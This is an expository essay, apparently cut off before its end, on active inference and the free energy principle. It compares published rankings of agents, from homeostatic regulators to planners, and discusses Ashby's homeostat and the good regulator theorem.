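# Ranking agents by how they predict: from homeostatic regulators to counterfactual cognisers

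## What it means to rank agents by how they predict

Active inference is a theory on which perception and action both reduce the mismatch between the predictions of a system's model and what the system senses. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed it from the mid-2000s, first for the brain and then for living things in general, and researchers have since applied it to bacteria, plants and robots. If all of these predict in some sense, the important differences between them are in how they predict, and several authors have ranked agents by those differences. The best-known ranking, in Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy's *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers* (2020), is meant to identify which organisms are cognitive. Whether consciousness begins at the same point in the ranking is a separate question.

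A small foraging animal whose energy reserve is falling might simply eat whenever the reserve gets low. This is homeostasis, which keeps a vital variable within bounds by correcting deviations after they occur. Or the animal might eat every day at dusk, hungry or not, because nights are long and it cannot feed in the dark. This is allostasis, a change in the body's state or behaviour ahead of an expected need. Or it might compare two patches before setting out, one near and poor, the other rich but exposed to hawks, and go where the likely results are better. It makes this choice by counterfactual inference, working out what it would sense under actions it has not taken, at least one of which it never will take.

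On an ordinary day all three animals may be equally well fed, but they fare differently when something changes. The animal that waits for a low reserve is in trouble if the reserve runs low at midnight. The animal that eats at dusk avoids this, but its habit reflects a stable pattern of days and nights. If it moved from a European winter to an Australian summer (an example from Corcoran and colleagues), it would take a long time to adjust and would do badly meanwhile. The animal that compares patches can respond to a situation it has never met, if its model contains the relevant facts.

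That doesn't make it the best adapted of the three. Comparing takes time and energy, and in a stable environment a habit that uses less of both may do just as well. An observer also can't always tell from an animal's behaviour which method it uses. Corcoran and colleagues point out that a rabbit might time its foraging to balance food against predators without representing either, because its daily rhythm already has the trade-off built in. So the rankings sort animals by the models that guide them, and understanding what such a model is takes a little theory.

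### Surprise and free energy

A generative model is a probabilistic model of how hidden causes, and sometimes the system's own actions, produce its sensory states. Mann, Pain and Kirchhoff (2022), in *Free energy*, give one small enough to write out in full. A cat is always in the kitchen or the bedroom, and it is always meowing or purring. Its owner has kept a tally:

| | Meow | Purr |
|---|---|---|
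| Kitchen | 40% | 20% |
| Bedroom | 10% | 30% |

The location is the hidden cause, the noise is the sensory state, and the table is the whole model.

Now the owner, sitting in the living room, hears a meow. The model gives meows a probability of 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The surprise of an observation *o* is its negative log probability, −ln *p*(*o*), so here it is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. A noise with a probability of 0.01 would have a surprise of about 4.6. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) warn in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* that this technical term does not mean the agent consciously feels surprised.

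Mann and colleagues also connect surprise to survival by simulating a creature that dies if its surface temperature reaches 4 units above or below zero. The creature's model assigns a probability of 0.4 to a temperature of 0, 0.05 to a temperature of 3, and zero to a temperature of 4. Surprise therefore rises from 0.9 at 0 to 3.0 at 3, and is infinite at 4. A version of the creature that pushed its temperature back towards zero survived, while a version that acted at random died after 80 steps. How surprising a state is depends on the kind of creature, since dry land is very surprising for a fish and not at all for a rabbit. An empty reserve is improbable for any forager, because foragers with empty reserves do not survive for long.

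Oddly, the same distribution represents both what the creature expects and what is good for it. Mann and colleagues call this unorthodox and say that it needs a justification. Van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2025), in *A concise mathematical description of active inference in discrete time*, offer a tidier treatment that gives the agent a separate distribution for its preferences, so that what it expects and what it wants can differ.

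A common objection is that an agent that minimises surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. The usual reply is that the agent also senses its own body. A forager that never leaves its burrow gets hungrier, and what it senses differs more and more from what its model predicts. This reply works for any creature with a metabolism, the kind of creature these rankings were first meant for.

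An agent usually cannot compute its surprise directly, because to find the probability of an observation it must add up the contributions of every hidden cause that might have produced it. The cat's observation had two possible causes, but a forager's include every combination of weather, plant growth, rivals and predators. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues note in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that the exact sum or integral is rarely feasible in practice.

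Variational free energy gets round this. It is a computable upper bound on surprise, and the cat shows how it behaves. Before the meow, the owner's best estimate was a 60% chance that the cat was in the kitchen. Keeping that estimate after the meow gives a free energy of 0.80. Jumping to certainty that the cat is in the kitchen gives 0.92. An estimate of 80% gives 0.69, which is the surprise itself, and no estimate gives less. It is also the answer that Bayes' theorem gives (0.4 divided by 0.5). In general:

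*F* = Σ *q*(*s*) ln [*q*(*s*) / *p*(*s*, *o*)] = *D*[*q*(*s*) ‖ *p*(*s* | *o*)] − ln *p*(*o*)

Here *s* is the hidden cause, *o* is the observation and *q* is the agent's current estimate, and the sum runs over the possible causes. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the estimate is from the correct Bayesian answer. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, so free energy is never less than surprise. The middle expression contains only the estimate, the model and the observation, all of which the agent has. The agent can therefore search among simple estimates for the one with the lowest free energy without computing *p*(*o*).

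Mann and colleagues are not convinced that this explains why organisms should minimise free energy in particular. The sum over causes is intractable only if the model is large or continuous, and they find no clear argument that organisms use such models. Free energy is also only one of many upper bounds on surprise, since adding any non-negative quantity to surprise gives one. These complaints are fair, and showing that an agent could compute free energy does not show that any animal does. But the ranking of foragers could still hold if animals turned out to use some other approximation, because eating at dusk would still differ from comparing patches.

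### Perception, action and the boundary between them

The two terms on the right of the formula give an agent two ways to reduce free energy. Through perception, it can revise its estimate, which shrinks the divergence and leaves the surprise unchanged. Through action, it can change what it senses, which changes the surprise. For example, an animal faced with a bright light can put the light out or turn away.

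Perception alone would not keep an organism alive. A forager can correctly perceive that its reserve is almost empty and still starve if it doesn't act. Corcoran and colleagues imagine a creature that responds to every shortage by adjusting itself, so that as food runs out, it slows its metabolism until it dies. Real organisms must keep some expectations fixed, especially those about vital variables, and act until the evidence matches them.

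This is enough to describe two of the foragers. The one that eats when its reserve is low has a fixed expectation about the reserve and acts on the shortfall. The one that eats at dusk has a model with a slower level, which tracks the time of day and raises the expected reserve as the light goes. A reserve that was acceptable at noon then falls short, so the animal eats. Having levels that track slower and slower regularities is called hierarchical depth. The animal that compares patches needs temporal depth, which is a model of what its own possible actions would lead to, and a way of scoring those actions. Variational free energy can't provide the score because it concerns only what the animal senses now and has sensed before. The theory instead uses expected free energy, which combines the risk of unpreferred outcomes with the ambiguity of the outcomes an action would bring.

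Describing what an agent senses and does also assumes a boundary between the agent and everything else. The theory defines this boundary as a Markov blanket, which is a set of states. Once these states are known, the inside and the outside carry no further information about each other. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, divide the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside influences the inside, and active states, through which the inside influences the outside. In their account of a single cell, the surface of the membrane corresponds to the sensory states and the actin filaments beneath it correspond to the active states.

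Researchers disagree about how seriously to take the line. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket as a tool for reasoning about networks of variables. Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are part of a scientist's model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be boundaries in the world. They argue that inferring the second from the first requires extra metaphysical premises. *The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that the two are one construct in different mathematical settings. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, prefer a continuum between the two readings.

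Researchers have not settled which systems have blankets. The early literature assumed that a blanket arises when the inside and outside of a system have no direct connection, but *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) questions this using two standard models from physics. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) cites a proof that essentially all systems have blankets as their number of dimensions grows, though these are "soft" blankets that leak. If nearly everything has a blanket, having one does not distinguish agents from other things. Organisms also take in matter, excrete it and change shape, so *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) allows the boundary to move. For the foragers, we can still safely treat the blanket as a way of specifying which variables belong to the animal.

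### The principle and the mechanism

The free energy principle is much more general than the account so far, because it need not involve an agent that has a model and uses it. Biologists often ask what things must do in order to exist, whereas Friston and colleagues ask what a thing must do if it exists. Their answer applies to anything that persists and has a boundary. *Design, Cups, and Blankets. A Free-Energy-Principle-Based Approach to Product Design* (2026) gives a careful recent version. If a system has a Markov blanket, and we can describe it as though it had a generative model that it keeps updating, then we can rewrite the equations for its behaviour as a descent on variational free energy.

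Friston and colleagues compare this to the principle of least action in physics, which does not describe how to throw a ball. They say that experiments cannot refute it because it is mathematics, but it is still open to mathematical criticism. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) found that an early derivation did not support its conclusion that the internal states of a system with a blanket encode beliefs about the outside. Later versions associate the beliefs with the most likely internal states instead, which the critique treats as a different proposal and does not refute.

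Active inference is easier to refute as an account of a mechanism than as a principle. Da Costa and colleagues distinguish the principle from a "process theory", a hypothesis about the computations and biological processes that might carry it out in the brain. Once someone proposes a particular generative model for a particular animal, experiments can count against it. Mann and colleagues give the example that if allostasis turned out to run on reinforcement learning (learning from reward), accounts of it in terms of free energy would be wrong, at least on the assumption that the two are rival computations. Unhelpfully, authors call both the principle and the mechanism "active inference".

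Ranking animals by how they predict requires finding out what their models represent, because a mathematical description that fits every persisting system cannot distinguish between them. Da Costa and colleagues state the principle this broadly: the most likely courses of action of any system meeting its conditions are those that minimise expected free energy. On this reading, all three foragers select among futures, and so does a bacterium, which leaves no basis for ranking them. Corcoran and colleagues avoid this problem by reserving expected free energy for agents that use a model to evaluate the consequences of policies, or possible courses of action. They also accept that a system may behave as if it minimised free energy without computing anything of the kind.

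### Alive, cognitive, conscious

Three questions tend to run together in this literature: whether a system is alive, whether it is cognitive and whether it is conscious.

The free energy principle does not settle even the question of what is alive. *Am I Self-Conscious?* (Friston, 2018) contrasts a drop of oil in water, which still has a measurable diameter after several minutes, with a drop of ink, which has dispersed. Friston writes that systems that keep returning to characteristic states resist disorder and are, in short, "living". But the oil drop is his first example of something that persists, and nobody thinks it is alive, so persistence is not enough to make something alive. In any case, the ranking does not measure life, since all three foragers are alive.

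Corcoran and colleagues place the boundary of cognition between the animal that eats at dusk and the animal that compares patches. They argue that only the second can detach itself from its present situation and consider alternatives. They do not claim to derive this boundary from the free energy principle, which they regard as neutral on how life and cognition are related. The biologist Humberto Maturana, by contrast, held that to live is to cognise. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks that everything with a mind is alive but many living things have no mind, and that cognition shades off gradually into other biological processes. Kiverstein and Sims, whose 2021 paper Mann and colleagues discuss, also start from the free energy principle but conclude that allostatic control is cognitive.

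Evidence about whether allostasis works by minimising free energy seems unlikely to decide between these last two views, though Mann and colleagues suggest it could. Both sides could accept the result and still disagree about whether to call the mechanism cognitive. Corcoran and colleagues draw the line for cognition at a particular point because a new ability appears there. They allow that they may be wrong and that cognition may emerge gradually as models grow deeper.

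Consciousness here means that there is something it is like to be the system. The criterion for cognition does not mention it. Corcoran and colleagues say that perception, as they use the word, need not involve conscious experience, and *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) observes that the free energy principle makes no inherent claims about the character of consciousness. Friston, however, proposes that a vegan is conscious and a virus is not, because the vegan has a model of the future consequences of her own actions. This is inconsistent with the same paper's glossary, which defines consciousness as the process of approximate Bayesian inference and would therefore count the virus as conscious.

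Friston's line falls so close to the one that Corcoran and colleagues draw for cognition that an argument for one can be mistaken for an argument for the other. Someone could accept the whole case about cognition and still ask why comparing two patches should feel like anything. An animal that eats only when its reserve runs low may well feel hunger, and the criterion doesn't establish that an animal that weighs up its options feels anything.

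## The published rankings and what each one measures

The oldest of these rankings, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's Tower of Generate and Test, predates active inference. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and *Kinds of Minds* (1996), Dennett sorted creatures by how they find out which behaviours work. *Towers and Trees* (Godfrey-Smith, 2025) describes the tower's four levels. Darwinian creatures adapt only through mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures (after the psychologist B. F. Skinner) also learn by trial and error during their lives. Popperian creatures (after the philosopher Karl Popper) can try out an option internally and reject it without performing it. Gregorian creatures (after the psychologist Richard Gregory) use social tools as well, especially language.

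Suppose a poisonous berry appears in a wood. Darwinian creatures that like the berry die, and after some generations few of them like it. A Skinnerian creature eats one, falls ill and avoids them afterwards. A Popperian creature that has seen a mouse die under the bush may reject the berry without tasting it, and a Gregorian creature can heed a neighbour's warning.

The tower measures where the testing happens, and therefore how much harm a mistake does. It doesn't measure how far ahead a creature looks. The animal that eats at dusk could be Darwinian or Skinnerian, depending on whether it inherited the habit or learned it. *Some different ways to think* calls the tower helpful but builds a different framework around the development of inner representation.

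Godfrey-Smith's environmental complexity thesis of 1996 gives a reason to expect a ranking, though it isn't one itself. According to the thesis, cognition evolved to coordinate behaviour with complexity in the environment, meaning variety or change. Complexity in behaviour is "the ability to do a lot of different things, in different conditions". Environmental variation matters only if tracking it would help the organism. Godfrey-Smith also argued, following the philosopher John Dewey, that cognition is most useful where distant conditions vary unpredictably but have a stable relationship to what the organism can sense. For example, smell helps an animal find ripe fruit only if it indicates where the fruit is, and a fixed habit would be enough if the fruit were always on the same tree.

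On a liberal reading of the thesis, a bacterium that changes its activity in response to chemical signals is cognitive, because it also coordinates its behaviour with its environment. Corcoran and colleagues think this reading hides important differences. They treat complexity as uncertainty and rank creatures by the kinds of uncertainty each creature's model can represent and reduce.

### Three models and four additions

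Corcoran and colleagues start with a simplified creature based on the bacterium *E. coli* and give it a richer model at each step. With the minimal model, the creature has a fixed expectation of plentiful nutrient and checks whether conditions are getting better or worse. It can't place a reading in a longer history, so a brief dip in nutrient may send it away from a good patch. The hierarchical model adds slower levels, so the creature can treat a cold morning as noise in a daily cycle. The counterfactual model adds temporal depth, which lets the creature compare policies, and Corcoran and colleagues place the start of cognition at this step.

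They illustrate the last step with birdsong. A bird needs hierarchical depth to recognise a neighbour's song, because a song has structure on several timescales. To choose which of two singers to listen to, it must also compare the expected results of listening to each. Only a creature that can make this comparison can take an epistemic action, an action chosen for the information it will yield. A creature with only hierarchical depth has to wait for its estimates to adjust slowly.

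This makes the criterion partly testable. Corcoran and colleagues would count *E. coli* as cognitive if experiments showed it seeking out information in order to plan later foraging, but not if a simpler mechanism explained the same behaviour. They expect many kinds of animal to meet the criterion, including some with counterfactual abilities far poorer than ours, and regard the difference as one of degree.

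Giovanni Pezzulo, one of the three authors of that ranking, later helped to write a looser one. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, in *The evolution of brain architectures for predictive coding and Active Inference* (2022), begin with a single loop that corrects deviations in body temperature. They describe four ways in which evolution could elaborate it:

- **Allostatic expansion** connects one sense to another. If dawn light predicts heat, the animal can start to cool itself before it warms up.
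- **Duplication** copies the loop for use in other behaviours, such as approach and escape.
- **Temporal depth** adds separate variables for past, present and future states.
- **Hierarchical depth** adds levels for events on different timescales.

Pezzulo and colleagues treat these as operations in an "evolutionary algebra" and state that their order does not affect the resulting design. That seems right if each operation applies to the whole model. It is less clear if evolution can add temporal depth to an animal's foraging loop but not to its escape loop, because an animal whose loops were copied before it acquired temporal depth could then differ from one whose loops were copied afterwards. Pezzulo and colleagues call their evolutionary history tentative and incomplete.

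### Reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour

In 2022, researchers reported that neurons grown in a dish had learned to play the video game Pong, and described the behaviour as sentient. Nobody knows what such a culture finds rewarding, so the experimenters gave it unpredictable noise whenever it missed the ball. Critics objected to the word "sentient", and Friston, Salvatori and colleagues responded in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023) by defining it and two other terms.

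Reactive behaviour brings about predicted sensations without anticipating what the action will lead to. Reflexes and simple homeostasis are examples. Sentient behaviour depends on a plan, which the agent makes by considering the sensory consequences of its possible actions. Intentional behaviour aims at a particular state of the world, perhaps many steps away. The last two differ formally by one term:

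sentient: *P*(*u*) = σ(−*G*)

intentional: *P*(*u*) = σ(−*G* − *H*)

Here *u* is a possible course of action, *G* is its expected free energy, and σ converts the scores into probabilities, so actions with lower scores are more likely. *H* is a penalty on actions that would put the goal out of reach. The agent calculates *H* by working backwards from the goal, which exposes dead ends without a long search forwards. When Friston and colleagues made a simulated game of Pong harder, an agent without *H* failed, and adding *H* restored its performance.

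Sentient and intentional agents differ partly in what they have preferences about. A sentient forager prefers certain sensations, such as a full stomach. An intentional forager can aim for a hidden state, such as being on the far side of a river, which it has to infer from what it senses. It can keep going while its next few sensations are no better than the present ones. Friston and colleagues leave open whether felt experience could be described mathematically in a similar way.

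Their lowest grade is very broad and includes Q-learning, in which a program learns from reward how valuable each action is in each situation, stores those values in a table, and picks the action with the highest value. Dennett would call such a program Skinnerian and place it above anything that cannot learn. In this ranking it is in the same grade as a thermostat, because it chooses from the table without predicting what its action will bring.

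### Inert, active, conservative and strange particles

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) classifies anything that has a Markov blanket, which it calls a particle even if it is as large as an animal. An active particle has active states, the part of the blanket through which the inside influences the outside, and an inert particle has none. A conservative particle is an active particle whose states have negligible random fluctuations, so it responds deterministically to outside influences. A strange particle is a conservative particle whose active states do not directly affect its internal states, so it must infer its own actions from what it senses, as it infers everything outside it.

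Strange particles are a subset of conservative particles, which are a subset of active ones, but the typology is not a scale of intelligence. The step from active to conservative depends on noise, which averages out in large things, and the authors note that one could argue that every macroscopic particle is conservative. They also compare the behaviour of conservative particles to a thermostat's. A thermostat might therefore count as conservative while a bacterium, buffeted by molecular collisions, might not.

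The step to strange particles looks more relevant to agency. Friston and colleagues write that a strange particle has beliefs about its own actions and, with them, a sense of selfhood. Their example is a feeding fish, which appears to an observer to be searching for food. By their account, the fish believes that it is being propelled through the water in a way that happens to deliver food to its mouth, and its movements make the belief true. They add that the fish is unaware that it is the agent of its actions, an awareness they reserve for particles with deeper models, so it is hard to see what remains of its sense of selfhood.

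In the typology, particles only look as if they make inferences, because an observer has no access to their internal states. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a theory of agency, is more restrictive. It argues that something is an agent because of how it is organised, that Markov blankets and active inference redescribe this organisation, and that having a blanket is not enough for life, autonomy or agency. If that is right, the typology can describe agents only after we have identified them in some other way.

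### Where the rankings conflict

The animal that eats at dusk is a good test of the rankings, because they place it so differently.

| Ranking | Grades, lowest first | What changes between grades | The animal that eats at dusk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Darwinian, Skinnerian, Popperian, Gregorian | Testing moves from generations to a single life, then to the head, then to culture | Darwinian or Skinnerian, depending on the origin of the habit |
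| Corcoran and colleagues | Minimal, hierarchical, counterfactual | Slower levels, then a model of the consequences of actions | Hierarchical, so not cognitive |
| Pezzulo and colleagues | A homeostatic loop with up to four additions, in any order | Allostatic link, duplication, temporal depth, hierarchical depth | A loop with an allostatic link |
| Friston and colleagues, on behaviour | Reactive, sentient, intentional | Planning by sensory consequences, then planning back from a goal | Reactive |
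| Friston and colleagues, on particles | Inert, active, conservative, strange | Active states, then negligible noise, then actions hidden from internal states | Unclear from the definition |

Much of the disagreement is about allostasis. Corcoran and colleagues attribute it to hierarchical depth. Pezzulo and colleagues explain it with only a sideways link between two senses at the same level, though they mention hierarchical accounts as an alternative. The paper on particles compares the step to strange particles with both the move from homeostasis to allostasis and the move to planning. It cites Corcoran and colleagues for the first comparison, although they mainly argue that allostasis and planning are different. It also gives curiosity as an example of allostatic behaviour, whereas Corcoran and colleagues hold that seeking information requires a counterfactual model.

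Corcoran and colleagues distinguish preparing for an event from comparing possible actions, and the distinction seems worth keeping. An animal can prepare for every night of its life without ever comparing two actions, and a ranking that merges preparing with comparing cannot separate that animal from one that does both.

Two of the papers also differ on whether a system must plan to count as "sentient", though neither usage implies that the system feels anything. In the 2023 paper on behaviour, it must. Corcoran and colleagues write that minimising expected free energy turns "sentient systems" into agents that reflect and plan, so their sentient systems include some that do not plan yet.

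### Matching models to animals

Corcoran and colleagues try to match each model to a group of organisms. The minimal model would apply to *E. coli* and other single-celled organisms, the hierarchical model to creatures such as fish and reptiles, and the counterfactual model to rodents, corvids (the crow family) and primates.

Corcoran and colleagues then explain why the lowest grade fails. Real bacteria combine information from several senses, adjust their metabolism to reliable patterns in their surroundings and switch policies according to context. There is even evidence of a daily rhythm in *E. coli*. The minimal model is therefore too simple for the organism that inspired it, and perhaps every living thing has some form of allostasis. If so, the lowest grade would be empty and most living things would fall into the second. Corcoran and colleagues ask whether it would then help to separate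 shallow hierarchies from deep ones, but they leave the question open. They draw the line for cognition higher up, so the problem with the lowest grade does not affect it.

In the 2023 paper, Friston and colleagues suggest that a thermostat is merely reactive, that insects might be sentient but not intentional, and that mammals might be intentional. Sentient behaviour here requires planning actions by their consequences, so an insect that showed it would appear to meet the criterion for cognition. Insects would then rank above fish if fish had only hierarchical models. Both sets of authors hedge, so the two rankings don't strictly contradict each other. Friston and colleagues use the insect example to illustrate their definitions and give no data on insects.

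Recording from an animal's neurons may not settle its grade either. Pezzulo and colleagues discuss a 2021 experiment by Torigoe and colleagues, who put zebrafish in a virtual environment. To avoid a shock, a fish had to swim to a red zone when the zone around it turned blue, and stay where it was when the zone turned red. In about a third of the fish, the researchers found neurons that responded to a mismatch between how the fish predicted the scenery would move as it swam and how it saw the scenery move. These fish were better at avoiding shocks. When the researchers stopped the scenery from responding to swimming, the fish kept beating their tails, plausibly because the mismatch never went away.

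This is good evidence that the fish were correcting prediction errors, but it doesn't show that they were comparing possible actions. Pezzulo and colleagues conclude that a loop with an allostatic link is enough for the task, though they accept that zebrafish may have deeper models.

### One scale or several

A single scale requires that, for any two agents, one ranks above the other or they tie. The four additions make this unlikely. Suppose one animal has slow hierarchical levels but cannot compare actions, while another compares its next two moves but has no model of days or seasons. Each can do something the other can't, and there is no obvious way to weigh one ability against the other. Corcoran and colleagues can use a single scale because their third model has both kinds of depth, but the second animal has no place on that scale.

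*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) describes agents by a "cognitive light cone", which represents the size of the goals an agent can pursue. A bacterium's cone extends to the local concentration of sugar, while a person can work to stabilise world food prices in the next century. The paper explicitly uses several dimensions, including reach in space, memory, anticipation, the complexity of goals and the variety of means available, which are related but need not increase together. A honey bee, for instance, might navigate over a large area but have a limited reach in time.

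That example does not refute the suggestion that insects plan. Pezzulo and Levin consider how far into the future an agent's goals extend, but behaviour counts as sentient if the agent represents the consequences of its actions at all. A bee that compared two flowers a second before landing would meet this criterion.

Another problem with giving each animal one grade is that new mechanisms usually leave older ones in place, as Pezzulo and colleagues point out. Fear seems to work this way, with either simple reactive circuits or more deliberative ones taking over depending on how close the predator is. The same rabbit might plan a route around a distant fox and bolt by reflex from a near one. It therefore makes more sense to grade the control of a particular behaviour than the whole animal.

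Corcoran and colleagues think that a single dimension would describe cognition better if cognition emerges gradually. That dimension would cover only cognition, and agents would still differ in other ways.

Even so, most of the rankings include a step at which an agent begins to evaluate actions before performing them. Dennett's Popperian creatures can do this, as can counterfactual and sentient agents, and it is one of the abilities that temporal depth makes possible. The step may well be important, but this agreement is weaker evidence of that than it would be if the rankings were independent. Corcoran and colleagues cite Dennett on this point, Friston is an author of three of the rankings, and Pezzulo is an author of two.

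### Whether a higher grade is better adapted

Corcoran and colleagues deny that a more elaborate model makes an organism better adapted. Two organisms of very different complexity can be equally good models of the same environment. The simplest creature in their paper, for example, can't tell one nutrient from another. If all the nutrients are equally good for it, the machinery needed to distinguish them would use energy for no benefit. But if its receptors also respond to useless molecules that are common in its surroundings, it needs a better model to avoid wasting its time.

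Pezzulo and colleagues express the trade-off as the evidence for a model, which equals its accuracy minus its complexity. An extra level that added one unit of accuracy and two units of complexity would therefore lower the evidence. They also equate evidence with evolutionary fitness, though they admit this is speculative and contested. The trade-off does not depend on that claim, because brain tissue uses a lot of energy. The trade-off also allows evolution to reduce complexity, and Corcoran and colleagues suggest that this is why some lineages have become simpler than their ancestors.

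Some environments may nonetheless favour greater depth. A bacterium with a steady supply of sugar is under no pressure to develop a richer model, but an animal's niche includes other organisms, and as these become harder to predict, a richer model is more likely to justify the resources it uses. Pezzulo and colleagues give the example of the "social brain" hypothesis, which holds that the need to predict other members of the group drove the growth of large brains in humans.

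## Thermostats, Ashby's homeostat and the good regulator theorem

Friston and colleagues class the thermostat as merely reactive. But Conant and Ashby took their good regulator theorem to show that every good regulator is a model of what it regulates. If they were right, even a thermostat would have something in common with an animal that compares patches.

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a coil of two metals that expand by different amounts, so the coil moves as the air warms or cools. Suppose the owner sets it to 20°C, with one degree of slack on either side. When the room cools to 19°C, the coil closes an electrical contact and the heater comes on. The room warms, the coil moves back, and at 21°C the contact opens and the heater goes off. The room then loses heat through its walls until it reaches 19°C again.

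At 20°C the heater may be on or off, depending on which limit the room reached last. The device retains nothing else about the past. No part of it corresponds to the weather or the time of day. If someone holds an ice cube against the coil, the heater will warm a room that is already too hot.

A thermostat also can't act until the temperature has changed. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, call this error-controlled regulation. It can never be perfect, since it needs an error to respond to. The paper contrasts it with a method that responds to the cause of the error. A cow uses both. If its blood cools, its muscles and liver generate more heat. But if ice-cold air blows past it, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because its skin has already detected the cold. A thermostat with a second sensor outside the window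 could likewise turn on the heating before the room cooled.

### Ashby's homeostat

W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. He wanted to explain how a machine could adapt to circumstances its designer had not foreseen. He began with "essential variables", such as body temperature and blood sugar, which an organism must keep within limits to survive. In the late 1940s he built the homeostat, a machine that searched for ways to keep its own variables within limits.

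The homeostat had four connected units, each with a pivoting magnet on top. Each unit sent the others a current that grew as its magnet turned further from the centre, and the currents a unit received turned its own magnet, so moving one magnet disturbed all four. With some settings of the connections the magnets drifted back to the centre, while with others each movement amplified the next until a magnet reached the end of its range.

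The positions of the magnets represented essential variables. Each unit also had a switch with 25 positions, whose values came from a published table of random numbers, according to Strix Research's summary of the design. When a magnet turned more than about 45° from the centre, its switch stepped from one position to the next, changing the unit's connections each time, until the magnet came back within bounds.

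If a thermostat is wired backwards, the heater comes on when the room is too hot. The room gets hotter, the heater stays on, and the device cannot correct the fault. When Ashby reversed a connection in the homeostat, the magnets swung out of bounds and the switches stepped until they reached settings that worked with the reversed connection. A thermostat has one loop, which follows a fixed rule, and the homeostat adds a slower loop that replaces the rule when it fails.

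The homeostat adapts without predicting. It gives up a set of connections only after they have failed, tries another blindly, and keeps no record of the ones it has tried. The introduction to a reprint of Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* compares these resets to random mutations in evolution. Grey Walter, a fellow cybernetician, unflatteringly called the homeostat a sleeping machine, as the philosopher Kathryn Nave (2022) recounts in *Every body's gotta eat*.

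Blind search also gets slow as a machine grows. Four switches with 25 positions each give 390,625 combinations, and trying them all at one per second would take four and a half days. With ten switches it would take about three million years. The homeostat didn't have to try every combination, since many were stable, but stable combinations tend to become rarer as units are added.

The homeostat shows that the ability to adapt is different from the ability to predict. It finds new behaviour by trial and error within its own lifetime, much as Dennett's Skinnerian creatures do. But it has no model of slow regularities or of possible actions, so it would rank no higher than a thermostat in Corcoran and colleagues' scheme.

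### Disturbances and responses

A regulator needs enough different responses to deal with what disturbs it. Ashby (1956) made this precise in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* as the law of requisite variety. Suppose a heater has three settings, there are nine possible outdoor temperatures, and each setting produces a different indoor temperature for each outdoor one. Each setting can then produce a given indoor temperature in only one of the nine cases, so that temperature can occur in at most three of them. At least three indoor temperatures will therefore occur, however well someone chooses the settings, and holding the room at one temperature would take nine settings. In general, with *d* disturbances and *r* responses, there are at least *d*/*r* outcomes.

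The law gives the number of responses that a regulator needs. Conant and Ashby's theorem concerns how the responses should depend on the state of the system. Here is a small case in which a controller can see the weather and choose a heater setting:

| | Mild | Cold | Freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Comfortable | Chilly | Chilly |
| Low | Hot | Comfortable | Chilly |
| High | Hot | Comfortable | Comfortable |

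Call the state of the system *S* (here the weather), the regulator's response *R* and the outcome *Z*. The theorem assumes the following:

- The system state and the response together determine the outcome.
- The system states have fixed probabilities, or probabilities that change only slowly.
- The regulator chooses its response with perfect information about the system state.
- A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome, *H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*), as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero when one outcome is certain.
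- All optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. (Conant and Ashby assume this only to keep the proof short.)

Under these assumptions, the simplest optimal regulator gives exactly one response to each system state, which defines a mapping *h* from *S* to *R*.

Suppose mild, cold and freezing weather are equally likely. A controller chooses low when it is cold and high when it is freezing, but in mild weather it tosses a coin between off and low. The room is then comfortable with probability 5/6 and hot with probability 1/6, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. (An example in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) has the same probabilities.) If the controller always chooses off in mild weather, the room is always comfortable and the entropy falls to zero.

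The proof generalises this step. If a regulator's response to one state sometimes leads to one outcome and sometimes to another, it can lower the entropy by always choosing the outcome that is already more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore always produces the same outcome from a given state. It might still choose at random between low and high in cold weather, when both settings make the room comfortable. Conant and Ashby exclude this as unnecessary complexity, which leaves a single response for each state.

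### Why the model is only a mapping

Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model because its responses are the system's states "seen through a mapping". But the mapping can discard almost everything about the system. In the table, a controller that turns the heater off in mild weather and sets it to high otherwise is optimal and simple, but its setting doesn't distinguish cold weather from freezing weather. If high made the room comfortable in all weather, a heater stuck on high would also be an optimal regulator and, by this definition, a model of the weather.

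The criterion of success is also odd, because entropy doesn't depend on which outcome occurs. A thermostat that reliably heated a room to 350°F (about 177°C) would score very well.

Conant and Ashby nonetheless concluded that a successful and efficient brain must learn by forming models of its environment. This doesn't follow if "model" has its ordinary meaning of something that represents how a system's parts or variables relate. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth, who studies the foundations of agency, writes that their paper might have "the most misleading title and summary" he has seen in mathematics. He points out that the proof gives the regulator the system's state directly, so a regulator that merely copied its input would qualify as a model.

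### When a regulator does need a model

In his first repair, Wentworth gives the regulator only data about the system and replaces minimum entropy with maximum expected utility. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it calculated the Bayesian probabilities of the system's states and chose its response using only those. A lookup table could produce the same responses, so this behaviour doesn't show that the regulator calculates the probabilities. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) also drops the assumption that the state and the response determine the outcome.

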